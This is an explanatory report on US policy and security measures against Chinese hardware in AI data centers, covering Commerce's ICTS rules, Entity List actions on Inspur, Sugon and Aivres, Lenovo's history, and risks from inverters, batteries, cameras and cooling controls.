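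An amendment by Representative Pat Harrigan would ban the Pentagon and its contractors from buying or using optical fiber made in China, according to Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Fiber is an odd priority if the concern is tampering, because plain fiber is only glass and a protective coating, while the transceivers at each end are much more capable. Dependence on Chinese suppliers is a better argument for the amendment.

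### How Commerce can block a transaction

The Commerce Department's power comes from Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in May 2019. The order declared a national emergency over technology from foreign adversaries and let the commerce secretary prohibit risky transactions. The final version of the department's information and communications technology and services (ICTS) rules, published in the Federal Register as *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*, took effect on February 4, 2025.

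To block a transaction, the secretary must find that it involves technology designed, developed, manufactured or supplied by a person or company that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. China, including Hong Kong and Macau, counts as an adversary. The secretary must also find an undue risk of sabotage, an undue risk of catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or another unacceptable risk to national security. The last category is so broad that the department can act on almost any type of national security risk.

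"Transaction" is also a broad term. It covers buying, importing, installing or using hardware, software and services, as well as later updates and repairs. Businesses complained that the vague wording could discourage even useful software updates. The department clarified some terms but kept the basic scope.

The words "designed" and "jurisdiction" are especially important for AI servers. A company organized under Chinese law is subject to Chinese jurisdiction even if its parent is Taiwanese. The rules could therefore cover a server board designed by a Taiwanese manufacturer's Shanghai subsidiary but built in Houston, which restrictions on assembly plants or Chinese brands would not cover.

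Commerce can review a transaction on its own initiative or after another agency refers it. If the transaction falls within the rules, the department consults other agencies and issues an initial determination, which proposes to prohibit the transaction, allow it or allow it with conditions. The companies can then respond with more information or negotiate changes. Commerce seeks agreement from the other agencies before making a final determination, and it publishes any prohibition. Companies that violate a prohibition can face civil or criminal penalties. The department can also make a rule for a whole class of transactions.

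The power to set conditions, which the department calls mitigation, could be valuable for security. For example, Commerce could let a data center use Chinese transceivers if an independent laboratory examined their firmware, the operator controlled all updates and the links were encrypted. The operator would then have to obtain some assurance about the product, which the FCC's listings don't require.

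### Kaspersky and connected cars

Commerce issued its first prohibition in June 2024, against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer, and its maker constantly updates it. The department concluded that the Russian government could exploit this access to steal data, install malicious software or withhold updates. Like Gilding's argument about Huawei, the decision relied mainly on what the company's home government could make the company do.

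Kaspersky offered to let outsiders verify its products, but Commerce decided that no conditions would reduce the risk enough. The main difficulty, which Gilding raised, is that a vendor can make safe software unsafe with the next update.

Kaspersky had to stop new American sales in July 2024 and updates that September. Existing customers could legally keep using the software, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. Kaspersky showed how much a vendor can do through an update when it used one to move many customers to another company's product. Some were surprised to find the new software already installed on their computers.

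The case took almost three years after the Justice Department referred it in 2021. A review that slow would be of little use against a particular AI server, because Nvidia updates its designs every year.

Commerce can restrict a whole class of products, as it did in the connected-car rule it completed in January 2025. The rule bans software from companies tied to China or Russia if it connects passenger cars to outside networks or automates driving, starting with the 2027 model year. The ban extends to those companies' connection hardware starting with the 2030 model year. The rule also stops carmakers that China or Russia controls from selling new connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there.

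A similar rule for data centers could ban firmware written by companies under Chinese jurisdiction while still allowing bare circuit boards and capacitors. That would target tampering more precisely than a ban on everything made in China, and manufacturers would have time to move the firmware work. It would still have the weaknesses of the car rule, which relies largely on companies' declarations about their suppliers. The car rule also exempts some software finished before March 2026 if no company tied to China or Russia maintains it afterward, so a backdoor already in the code could remain.

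### The shelved data center measure

The Commerce Department had prepared restrictions on sales of Chinese equipment for US data centers. In February 2026, Reuters reported, in an article carried by The Standard, that the administration had shelved them ahead of a planned April meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. It had also shelved measures against Chinese phone companies, TP-Link's routers and Chinese electric trucks. Reuters' sources linked these decisions to the October 2025 trade truce, in which China delayed export restrictions on rare-earth minerals.

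Two of the sources said leaders of the office in charge told staff after the truce to "focus on Iran and Russia". In January 2026 the department removed the office's head. One source said her replacement, Katelyn Christ, might revive some of the measures if relations with China worsened.

The department replied that it was actively using its powers against risks from foreign technology, but critics were not reassured. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that just as the United States was trying to escape dependence on Chinese rare earths, it was letting Beijing gain new leverage. David Feith, who later urged the FCC to ban parts from any company under an adversary's jurisdiction, warned that data centers could become "remotely controlled islands of Chinese digital sovereignty".

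Feith's warning goes well beyond the public evidence about optical transceivers, though it would be more plausible for power equipment or management systems that a vendor controls remotely. Pottinger's point about dependence is stronger, but it also helps explain the administration's caution, because China could retaliate by withholding minerals that American manufacturers need.

Two House Democrats wrote to the commerce secretary on February 23 to ask what the department had paused, who had ordered the pause, and whether anyone had assessed the consequences for security (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Kamlager-Dove Demand Secretary Lutnick Provide Answers*, 2026). They mentioned the measures on routers, phone companies and trucks but not the one on data centers, which suggests that data center hardware wasn't yet a prominent issue in Congress.

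Commerce doesn't appear to have revived its data center measure. The FCC's router listing and draft ban on Chinese transceivers now serve part of that measure's purpose. Reuters' August report, published by Gulf Times, describes the draft ban as an attempt to keep Chinese technology out before it becomes embedded in the supply chain.

On November 18, AsiaOne reported that the transceiver ban was moving forward, though officials could still drop it. Amazon, Google, Meta, CoreWeave and Cisco had joined Microsoft in lobbying against it. Executives told officials that their companies might need up to ten years to comply and that China might stop exporting indium phosphide, which American transceiver makers also need. The companies have an interest in giving a long estimate, and a ban limited to new models would not require them to replace everything at once.

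The lawyer Jeydel argues in *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* that the FCC's activity raises serious questions about the purpose and future of the Commerce office. The shift toward the FCC also has a drawback for security, because Commerce has a procedure for hearing the companies and can require safeguards on equipment that remains in use, while the FCC mainly controls which models can enter the market.

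### An AI company with no federal contracts

The purchasing bans don't directly apply to an AI company that neither sells to the government nor leases federal land. It still benefits from them if it rents from a large cloud provider that has removed Huawei equipment to keep its federal contracts. A company that builds its own cluster doesn't get this protection.

Section 5949 could also affect the company indirectly. Manufacturers may remove SMIC, CXMT and YMTC chips from all their products to avoid making a separate version for the government. Under the proposed rule, some chip designers that buy from SMIC would also have to tell private customers when a product contains a banned chip, though a sentence in marketing material could satisfy this requirement.

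Commerce's power applies to the AI company whether or not it has federal contracts. The department could prohibit the company from buying a Chinese part, installing one or accepting the vendor's firmware updates. The power is less certain abroad, because the order's tests for sabotage and damage to infrastructure concern systems in the United States. Part B more clearly covers a contractor's data centers in other countries.

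Part B applies automatically, while Commerce's power has no effect until officials use it. As of early December 2026, neither the purchasing rules nor any Commerce decision stopped an American AI company without federal contracts from using Innolight transceivers to connect its own cluster.

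## Restrictions on the Chinese server makers Inspur, Sugon and Lenovo

The Commerce Department has put the Chinese companies Inspur and Sugon on its Entity List, which restricts what they can buy from American suppliers. An American AI company without federal contracts could still fill its cluster with their servers, because the list doesn't restrict their sales to American customers. Lenovo, the best-known Chinese server maker, isn't on the list and sells its servers openly in the United States.

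Inspur's presence on the Entity List is not evidence that officials have judged its servers unsafe to use, although they may think so. News reports often call the list a "blacklist", which can suggest such a judgment.

### Denying chips and refusing servers

An export restriction is meant to keep American technology away from a foreign company or its government, while an import or purchasing ban is meant to protect the buyer. A government can have good reason to impose one without the other. For example, it might want to stop Sugon from building supercomputers for the Chinese military even if Sugon's servers are safe to use in Texas.

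| Measure | Purpose | Inspur | Sugon | Lenovo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Deny the company American technology | Since 2023 | Since 2019 | Not listed |
| Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | Keep its products out of military purchases | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Section 889 | Keep its products away from agencies and their contractors | Not named | Not named | Not named |
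| FCC's Covered List | Keep new models off the US market | Not named | Not named | Not named |

Of these measures, only the Pentagon's list restricts purchases of Inspur or Sugon servers, and it applies only to the military. Its latest version, in the Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), cites Inspur's affiliations with China's industry ministry and the agency that oversees its defense industry. Sugon's cited affiliations include an indirect one with the Chinese army. The notice doesn't explain what these affiliations consist of, and it doesn't mention the security of either company's products.

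The Entity List makes an Inspur server awkward to own, because a buyer who returned a broken one to Inspur for repair would be exporting it and would need a license. The listing also makes Inspur's servers less attractive by limiting the company's supply of American GPUs. But it can also make the servers harder to inspect, as Britain found with Huawei's equipment when sanctions pushed Huawei toward unfamiliar chips.

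### Sugon and the companies around it

Sugon, formally Dawning Information Industry, makes servers and supercomputers. The US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List in June 2019, along with four related or similar organizations. The law firm Thompson Hine's *U.S. Government Adds Five Chinese Entities to Entity List* (2019) gives grounds unrelated to backdoors in Sugon's servers, including China's effort to build exascale supercomputers, which perform at least a billion billion calculations a second. Sugon had also publicly acknowledged that its computers had military uses and users.

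Since the 2019 listing, suppliers have needed a license to send Sugon anything covered by US export rules, including goods already outside the United States. The listing also covered Higon, a chip company that Sugon controlled, and two ventures Higon shared with the American chipmaker AMD.

Other companies soon took over some of Sugon's role. The New York Times reported in 2024 that former Sugon executives had founded the server maker Nettrix about six months after the listing, and that it had become one of China's largest makers of AI servers, with Nvidia and Intel among its partners. Nettrix had been able to buy American chips for about five years when Commerce listed it in March 2025. The same batch of 80 additions, covered in Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*, included the Suma companies, which had supplied Sugon.

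### Inspur and its American affiliate

Inspur was China's largest server maker when the US Commerce Department blacklisted it in March 2023. Nvidia had called the company "fantastic", and Intel was a major supplier, according to Data Center Dynamics' *US government blacklists China's largest server maker Inspur*. The Pentagon had linked Inspur to the Chinese military in 2020. Intel briefly paused chip sales to the company, but the Pentagon's designation carried no sanctions at the time.

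The 2023 listing named only the parent, Inspur Group. Under the rules then in force, a separately incorporated subsidiary wasn't automatically covered, so American companies could still sell to the subsidiary that made most of the servers. In March 2025 Commerce added that subsidiary and five others, one of them in Taiwan. In its Federal Register notice (2025), Commerce accused them of helping Inspur develop supercomputers for military use, particularly by acquiring or trying to acquire American technology. Inspur did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*.

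Commerce did not list Aivres, a California server maker formerly called Inspur Systems. The company changed its name after the 2023 listing but kept its offices and staff, according to a New York Times investigation summarized in Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech*. Kommersant's *CBS* (2026) reports that Aivres also has Nvidia's highest partner status.

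Aivres has come to look more distant from Inspur, according to Asia Times. In August 2023, Inspur's listed server company still described Aivres as a wholly owned subsidiary, but its next annual report, in April 2024, no longer listed Aivres. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Inspur held a stake of about a third, which PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* describes as a stake in Aivres's parent rather than in Aivres itself. Some Chinese commentators say that China Greatwall, a state-owned technology group, now controls Aivres, but they haven't cited any official announcement.

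Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, by the New York Times' count. More than $3 billion of this was computers with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which American companies can't sell to China. The buyers included Megaspeed and Aolani, cloud companies whose customers were Chinese. In a separate case, the Journal traced 32 racks with about 2,300 Blackwell GPUs from Aivres, through an Indonesian company, to a Chinese AI firm.

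Much of this trade may have been legal. Until November 2026, US rules generally let Chinese companies rent Nvidia GPUs in other countries. But a company can't buy American technology on behalf of a listed one, so the legality depends largely on whether Aivres was working for Inspur or for itself. The unchanged offices and staff suggest that the two were still close, but don't prove that Aivres was buying for Inspur. The US government has not accused Aivres of wrongdoing, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips to two Chinese-owned California* (2026). Nvidia told the Times that it sells only to well-known partners that work with it to comply with export rules.

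In September 2025, Commerce extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed companies, as Cleary Gottlieb's *US Significantly Expands Export Control Restricted Party Lists to Reach Affiliates* describes. The administration suspended the rule that November, initially for a year, as part of its trade truce with China. The rule wouldn't have applied to Aivres anyway, because Aivres is American and Inspur's reported stake in it is too small.

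Adding Aivres to the Entity List would also be awkward because the list is for foreign parties, and Nvidia's sale of a GPU to a company in California isn't ordinarily an export. Commerce can bar an American company from exporting, but usually only if it finds a violation or expects one soon. In May 2026, Commerce issued guidance requiring licenses for sales of advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company is located. It is disputed whether Aivres has such a parent. Six months later, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) still described Aivres as an Nvidia customer.

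Commerce has since acted against Megaspeed, one of Aivres's customers. Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, had asked the department to investigate Megaspeed after a report that its chips passed through an Inspur subsidiary. Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips since June 2024, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). In November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies, but not Aivres, on the Entity List, citing a significant risk that they would divert chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that Commerce didn't say they had done so.

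All these measures concern where the GPUs go. An American AI developer deciding whether to buy a server from Aivres worries instead about whether people with ties to Inspur wrote the server's firmware or could change it later. No rule prevents a private company from buying one.

### How Lenovo became an American supplier

Lenovo got much of its business from IBM, with the US government's approval. It agreed to buy IBM's personal computer division in 2004, and the committee that reviews foreign takeovers for security risks cleared the deal the next year. In 2014 the committee let Lenovo buy IBM's line of x86 servers, the standard kind used in most data centers, for about $2 billion. Officials reportedly worried that Chinese spies could access the servers remotely through maintenance work. The Navy, which had IBM servers on its Aegis warships, then started looking for replacements.

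The government had already become a more cautious customer. In 2006 the State Department ordered about 16,000 Lenovo desktop computers, some for classified networks. After a congressman objected to Lenovo's Chinese ownership, the department said it would use them only for unclassified work. Lenovo replied that the computers were made at former IBM plants in North Carolina and Mexico, which did not address the objection to its ownership.

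In 2013 the Australian Financial Review reported that intelligence agencies in several Western countries had kept Lenovo computers off their most secret networks since the mid-2000s, after finding hidden weaknesses in hardware and firmware. Australia's defense department denied banning Lenovo. In 2021 Bloomberg published testimony from a 2010 court case in which a former Marine network manager said the US military had found Lenovo laptops in Iraq with an added chip that sent data to China. Lenovo said it didn't know of the testimony and that the military had never raised such a concern with it. The testimony is weak evidence because nobody has published a photograph or analysis of the chip, although a court witness has more to lose by lying than an anonymous source does.

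The best-documented incident had a commercial motive. In late 2014 Lenovo began selling consumer laptops with advertising software from Superfish, a Californian company. The software made each laptop trust a certificate that Superfish controlled so that it could insert advertisements into encrypted web pages. Every laptop used the same secret key, and a researcher quickly extracted it. An attacker on the same Wi-Fi network as one of these laptops could then have impersonated a bank's website without triggering a warning.

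Lenovo at first said it saw no security problem, then apologized and released a removal tool. In 2017 it settled with the Federal Trade Commission and 32 states, and paid the states $3.5 million. It disagreed with the allegations and said it knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw. Superfish was ordinary software rather than firmware, and nothing suggests that the Chinese state was involved, so it was not the kind of tampering that matters for a cluster.

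Another episode in 2015 more closely resembles the risk with servers. Firmware on some Lenovo consumer computers reinstalled a Lenovo program even after the owner had wiped the disk and installed a clean copy of Windows. Lenovo used a feature that Microsoft had designed for manufacturers, but many owners were surprised that this was possible. Lenovo withdrew the program after researchers found a security flaw.

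In July 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general criticized the Army and Air Force for buying commercial electronics with known security risks, including well over a thousand Lenovo products worth about $2 million. The audit repeated earlier warnings, including one from military intelligence staff in 2016 that Lenovo computers could bring compromised hardware into the Pentagon's supply chain. The auditors reviewed how the services bought equipment and did not take any Lenovo computers apart. They also criticized purchases of cameras from GoPro, an American company, so being named in the audit did not mean that the auditors had found Chinese espionage.

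Lenovo still does business in the United States. The Pentagon left it off the 2026 list of Chinese military companies, which includes Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. *Nvidia Puts Enterprise Pressure On Intel, AMD With Vera RTX Pro Servers* (Martin, December 2026) lists Lenovo with Cisco, Dell and HPE as makers of Nvidia-validated servers due in the first half of 2027.

### Which country Lenovo belongs to

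Lenovo is a Hong Kong company with main offices in Beijing and North Carolina. Legend Holdings of Beijing is its largest shareholder, with nearly a third of the shares. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, owns about 29% of Legend. The state's indirect financial interest in Lenovo, calculated by multiplying the two stakes, is roughly 9%, though this figure understates the largest shareholder's influence when the other shares are widely spread.

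Lenovo has long described itself as a publicly traded global company rather than a Chinese state enterprise. That is accurate about its ownership, but it doesn't address the argument that Beijing can also put pressure on private-sector companies, especially one with senior managers and many engineers in China.

Whether a vendor restriction would cover Lenovo therefore depends on how it is worded. A ban on companies majority-owned by the Chinese state would not cover it. Commerce's ICTS rules could apply because they count Hong Kong as part of China. They also treat a dominant minority shareholder as a possible source of control, so they might cover Aivres as well. Officials who name companies individually can avoid the question of ownership, but they still have to decide whether to list Lenovo. A broad listing would affect the many American offices and schools that use its PCs, which is probably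 one reason officials have hesitated.

A location restriction works no better. Lenovo has plants in China, Mexico, Hungary, India and elsewhere, and its factory in Monterrey builds servers for North America. A ban on Chinese-made servers would allow the Monterrey servers but block a Dell server assembled in China. Lenovo also supplies its own software for its servers' management controllers, and its engineers in several countries could contribute to the same release. A buyer who knows that a server was built in Monterrey therefore knows little about that software, which is what most needs checking.

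### Market shares and American clusters

The research firm IDC estimated that Inspur's listed server company and Lenovo each had around 4% of world server revenue in late 2025. The mostly Taiwanese manufacturers that sell directly to cloud companies had more than half. Sugon sells mainly in China and was not among the five largest brands.

Nobody publishes these companies' shares of American AI clusters, but the shares are probably small. Inspur's and Sugon's main customers are Chinese, and the Aivres exports that reporters traced went to Southeast Asia. Lenovo is the most likely of the three to supply an American AI company. It has said that eight of the world's ten largest public cloud companies are customers, though some of those ten are Chinese and a customer might buy only ordinary servers. Google and Amazon have their own designs, so they are less likely to choose a complete Lenovo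 system than a smaller cloud company or a business building its own cluster.

A Chinese company can also own the firm that leases out a cluster's machines. *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026) describes RiCloud AI, a San Jose company with preferred access to Nvidia's GPUs. An investigation for CBS News found that a company in Shenzhen owns RiCloud. RiCloud's customers include a Taiwanese whiskey company that signed a $120 million deal to lease Nvidia-powered servers, though it had earned a profit of only $609,000 the year before.

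Tighter export rules might bring more hardware of uncertain history onto the American market. In November 2026, after Commerce restricted GPUs in data centers that serve Chinese companies, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping GPU servers to four Southeast Asian countries. CNBC found an "unusually high" number of Nvidia GPUs for sale, including thousands of B300s, a high-end Blackwell model. Many had probably been meant for data centers with Chinese customers. American buyers short of GPUs may be tempted to buy them, and would need to find out who had held them since they left the factory.

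## Power, cooling, camera and building-control equipment in data centers

An AI company that keeps Chinese servers out of its cluster may still rely on Chinese batteries for power and Chinese cameras at its doors. A power or cooling failure can stop every server in the building.

### What surrounds the servers

Electricity reaches a large data center at high voltage, and transformers lower the voltage to a level the building can use. Circuit breakers cut the current when there is a fault. Some sites also have a solar farm or a big battery connected to the grid. Both supply direct current, so they need inverters to convert it to the alternating current the grid uses. If grid power fails, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) runs the servers from batteries until diesel generators start.

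Nearly all of this power turns into heat. In a liquid-cooled cluster, pumps push coolant through the racks to carry the heat away. A building-management system monitors and adjusts the cooling, and often the power equipment too.

Rystad Energy's *US executive order targets Chinese grid hardware* (2026) has the best recent figures on US dependence on Chinese power equipment. China supplied half of US lithium-ion battery imports by value in the year to June 2026, but only 3% of transformer imports and under 1% of breaker imports. These figures are not limited to data centers, and they exclude equipment made in the United States. Chinese inverter exports to the United States fell 34% in value between 2022 and 2025. Huawei, the world's largest inverter maker, left the US market in 2019.

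Comparable figures for pumps, door controls and building-management systems are hard to find. The best-known suppliers, such as Vertiv, Schneider Electric and Johnson Controls, are American or European, but they also use Chinese parts or factories.

| Equipment | Software and network connection | Dependence on Chinese makers | What misuse could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers and breakers | Little in the hardware itself, but often networked sensors and controls | Low | Cut power; damage parts that take years to replace |
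| Inverters | Firmware, usually with remote access | Falling | Cut power or disturb the grid |
| Large batteries | None in the cells; both in the control system | High | Remove backup power; possibly start a fire |
| UPS | Firmware, usually with a network card | Mostly Western brands, often with Asian batteries | Stop all the servers at once |
| Diesel generators | Electronic controller, often networked | Low | Leave the site without backup; wreck the generator |
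| Coolant pumps | Electronic controller, usually networked | Unclear | Overheat servers and force them to shut down |
| Cameras | Each is a small networked computer | High worldwide, lower at large US sites | Observe staff, screens and keypads; open a way into other networks |
| Door controls | Networked controllers and a database of badges | Unclear | Let intruders in or lock staff out |
| Building-management system | Ordinary computers connected to hundreds of devices | Mostly Western brands | Change cooling across the site; open a way into other networks |

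Some of these dangers are well established from cases that did not involve Chinese equipment. In a 2007 test, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by remotely opening and closing its breaker at the wrong moments. In 2013, thieves used a refrigeration contractor's login to get into the network of the American retailer Target, then stole about 40 million payment card numbers.

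### Undocumented radios in inverters

In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts who take grid equipment apart had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. One of its two unnamed sources said batteries from several Chinese suppliers also contained such devices, including cellular radios, according to a version of the story in The Watch. Utilities usually put a firewall between an inverter and its maker, but a hidden radio could let the maker bypass it.

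The sources didn't name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. Schneier (2025) called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*.

The Department of Energy's laboratories later inspected about 30 inverters. The department shared the results with the industry but did not publish them. Its report, dated January 20, 2026, found "no definitive evidence" that anyone had deliberately added malicious wireless functions, as Groom reported for Reuters. Two inverters communicated in ways that differed from their documents, but the laboratories judged the differences unintentional. Such differences can arise innocently because, as the department noted, a product's documents often list only the communication features that the maker has activated (pv magazine, *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices*,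 2026).

These results seriously weaken the Reuters story, but they don't disprove it. The laboratories may not have examined the same models as Reuters' sources, and tests of inverters can't settle the claim about batteries. Thirty inverters is also a small sample. Even if the laboratories had chosen them at random, finding no malicious radios would only rule out a rate above one in ten, with about 95% confidence.

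There is better evidence that manufacturers can misuse the access they already have. US security agencies cited a case in which a foreign manufacturer, after a commercial dispute with a distributor, remotely disabled inverters it had already sold, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices*. The manufacturer was probably Deye, a Chinese company whose inverters stopped working in several countries in late 2024. A buyer who searched those inverters for secret radios could easily have missed this risk.

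### The batteries at Camp Lejeune

In 2023 the utility Duke Energy opened an 11-megawatt battery system at Marine Corps Base Camp Lejeune in North Carolina. The batteries came from CATL, a Chinese company and the world's largest battery maker. More than two dozen Republican lawmakers asked the defense secretary to reverse the installation, and Duke disconnected the batteries that December, as Martina (2023) reported. Two months later Duke said it would replace them with batteries from an American or allied supplier and stop choosing CATL for its civilian projects by 2027.

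Neither Duke nor the government reported tampering or a specific security flaw. Duke's executives told congressional staff they were confident the batteries were secure, according to Martina (2024). The lawmakers based their case on CATL's ties to the Chinese Communist Party and on what an attacker might be able to do.

CATL said the storage products it sold in the United States contained only passive devices with no communication interfaces. Duke said the batteries had no connection to the base's network, but Energy-Storage.news' *CATL battery storage unit disconnected at Marine Corps installation* reported that they were connected to Duke's own system. Both companies could be right, because someone other than the cell maker can supply the controls a battery installation needs. Security experts told Reuters that hackers might use such communication equipment to send repeated surges into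 the grid. If that was the main risk at Camp Lejeune, Duke could have reduced it by inspecting or replacing the controls while keeping the cells.

### Flaws in Hikvision and Dahua cameras

The evidence against Chinese cameras is much more concrete, although it concerns flaws rather than proven tampering. In March 2017 Hikvision reported a flaw that let outsiders get into some of its cameras without a valid password. The researcher who found it called it a backdoor, but nobody has shown that Hikvision put it there on purpose.

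Attackers were still trying to use the flaw in 2025. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added it to its list of exploited flaws only in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Adds Hikvision Vulnerability KEV Catalog* (2026). Attackers can use published tools to exploit the flaw and steal passwords and snapshots from a camera, according to the security company SOCRadar (2026).

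A second Hikvision flaw, from 2021, is worse for a data center because it lets an attacker run commands on the camera and perhaps attack other machines from there. *CVE-2021-36260*, an entry in GCVE's vulnerability database, records attempts to exploit it as recently as October 2026. The security company Hive Pro (2026) lists a Dahua login flaw and four flaws in Hikvision products in an advisory on attacks.

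CISA listed the 2017 Hikvision flaw on the same day as one in industrial controllers from Rockwell Automation, an American company, according to The Hacker News' *Hikvision and Rockwell Automation CVSS 9.8 Flaws Added to CISA KEV Catalog* (2026). These controllers run pumps and other machinery. Rockwell has offered workarounds but no fix, according to VPNCentral's *CISA adds critical Hikvision and Rockwell Automation flaws to KEV catalog*. An operator who removed every Chinese camera would still have to protect controllers like these.

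Section 889 already gives federal contractors a reason to avoid Hikvision and Dahua cameras. But both companies have also made cameras that other companies sell under their own brands, so the logo on a camera may not be its manufacturer's.

### Which inverters the FCC listed

On July 28, 2026, the FCC added foreign-made power inverters to its Covered List. The security agencies behind the decision warned that foreign firms could turn inverters off or use them to collect data (FCC, 2026). The agencies also wanted to reduce dependence on imports.

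The July definition covered devices that convert power between direct and alternating current and can communicate remotely. This included much of the backup power equipment inside buildings. The law firm Wiley expected the definition to affect battery backup systems in data centers (*FCC Adds Foreign Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*).

On August 20 the FCC narrowed the listing after a new determination from the Pentagon. The listing now covers an inverter only if it is "utility-interactive", meaning it is designed to work alongside the grid and sometimes send power to it. The FCC also confirmed that wired connections count, so an operator can't avoid the listing by choosing Ethernet over Wi-Fi. It removed rectifiers, which only convert alternating current to direct current (Martin, 2026, *Updated Foreign Inverter Ban*). Data centers use many rectifiers to power their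 servers.

Applied to new, foreign-made models with a remote connection, the two definitions work out roughly like this:

| Equipment | July definition | August definition |
|---|---|---|
| Inverter for a battery that sometimes supplies the grid | Covered | Covered |
| Inverter for a grid-connected solar farm | Covered | Covered |
| Inverter for a solar farm that can't connect to the grid | Covered | Not covered |
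| Ordinary UPS inside the data center | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| UPS that can also send power to the grid | Covered | Probably covered |
| Diesel generator that produces alternating current directly | Not covered | Not covered |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also thinks an ordinary UPS is now less likely to be covered, though it advises checking individual models. The listing doesn't cover solar panels or battery cells. A data center could therefore install a grid battery with CATL cells if it used an American-made inverter.

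The Pentagon left out other inverters on the grounds that their failure would have only "local impacts". That may be good enough for grid operators, but an AI developer could lose its whole cluster to a local failure.

Problems inside data centers can also disrupt the grid. In July 2024, about 60 data centers in northern Virginia switched to backup power almost at once after a fault on a power line, removing roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. An attacker who controlled enough UPSs might be able to cause a similar drop deliberately.

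### Replacing equipment or isolating it

President Trump's August 26 order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), gives the Department of Energy a more flexible power to block purchases of grid equipment from companies tied to certain foreign countries, including China, if it finds a security risk. The department can also tell owners to isolate, disconnect or replace equipment they already have. It must first consider the effect on reliability and whether secure replacements are available.

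The order mainly restricts vendors, whereas the FCC's inverter listing restricts equipment by location. The order also covers firmware, maintenance and remote access. These can be harder to trace than hardware because different companies in different countries may write, host and update a product's software, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out in a separate alert. The department has until December 24 to publish its rules.

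It is unclear how far the order applies inside a data center. Its list includes uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs) that support critical infrastructure, and Rystad Energy reads this as covering data centers' own backup batteries. But the definition refers to equipment used in grid substations, control rooms and power stations, which doesn't obviously describe a UPS beside a server hall. The order is more likely to affect a data center that has its own power plant or substation.

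Companies affected by the order supported its aim but wanted restrictions based on what equipment does and can do, rather than on geography (Trabish, 2026, *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*). They have a commercial interest in looser rules, but the public evidence supports them on this point, because a networked controller is far more useful to an attacker than a battery cell.

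Replacing a product ends its maker's access to the site, but replacing batteries could be slow and expensive. China supplies half of US lithium-ion battery imports, and Rystad Energy sees no single country that could make up for that share. South Korea supplies only 15% and Japan 13%.

Isolation makes equipment from any manufacturer harder to reach. The operator puts building systems on a separate network with no route to the internet, the company's offices or the cluster. If staff elsewhere need temperature readings, a one-way link can send the data out without letting commands in. The operator also turns off vendors' remote access, and technicians test updates on a spare machine before installing them on site. This takes more staff time, and vendors can't monitor a pump's readings to warn the operator that the pump is about to fail.

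A separate network won't stop a device that has its own cellular radio, so someone has to open samples and check for radios. It also won't stop firmware that is triggered by a timer, or malicious code on a technician's laptop. For these cases an operator needs manual overrides, such as a switch that bypasses the UPS and pump controls that work without the building's software. When hackers blacked out parts of Ukraine in December 2015, they also sabotaged backup power in some of the utilities' control rooms, but crews restored electricity within hours by closing breakers by hand.

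The best choice depends on the equipment. Cameras are cheap to replace, so there is little reason to keep a suspect one. For a large battery, it makes more sense to keep the cells and replace or isolate the controls.

### Why sabotage needs a different defense

A physical cap on outbound traffic can stop a thief from taking the model weights, but it does not protect the cooling pumps, because a saboteur needs only a short incoming command or a timer already in the firmware.

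The emergency response also differs. An operator who suspects theft can disconnect the cluster from outside networks and investigate, but one who suspects the cooling controllers can't turn them off without the racks overheating within minutes. Servers normally slow down or shut off before heat destroys them, so the most likely result is a lost training run, but a coolant leak or power surge could ruin hardware.

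Defending against sabotage therefore means being able to keep running or recover quickly. Operators can install spare pumps, add temperature cutoffs that don't depend on software, and stock parts that take a long time to arrive. As with optical transceivers, spares should come from more than one maker where possible, which is an argument against buying everything from one trusted vendor.

Some precautions help protect against both theft and damage. For example, keeping cameras and building controls off the cluster's network makes it harder for a thief to get in through them. Other precautions reduce one risk but increase the other. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training so that they can resume after a failure. Storing a copy at a second site protects it if the first is wrecked, but also creates a second place from which the model's weights could be stolen.

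## China's restrictions on American hardware

Chinese officials distrust American chips for much the same reasons that American officials distrust Huawei. The makers answer to a rival government and keep updating their products after delivery. Chinese officials can also cite documented cases of US agencies altering exported routers. China publishes less about its restrictions than the United States does, so the only public evidence for several of them is news reports with unnamed sources.

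### The Micron decision

On March 31, 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, announced a security review of the American memory maker Micron. Seven weeks later it ruled that Micron had failed and told operators of critical information infrastructure to stop buying the company's products.

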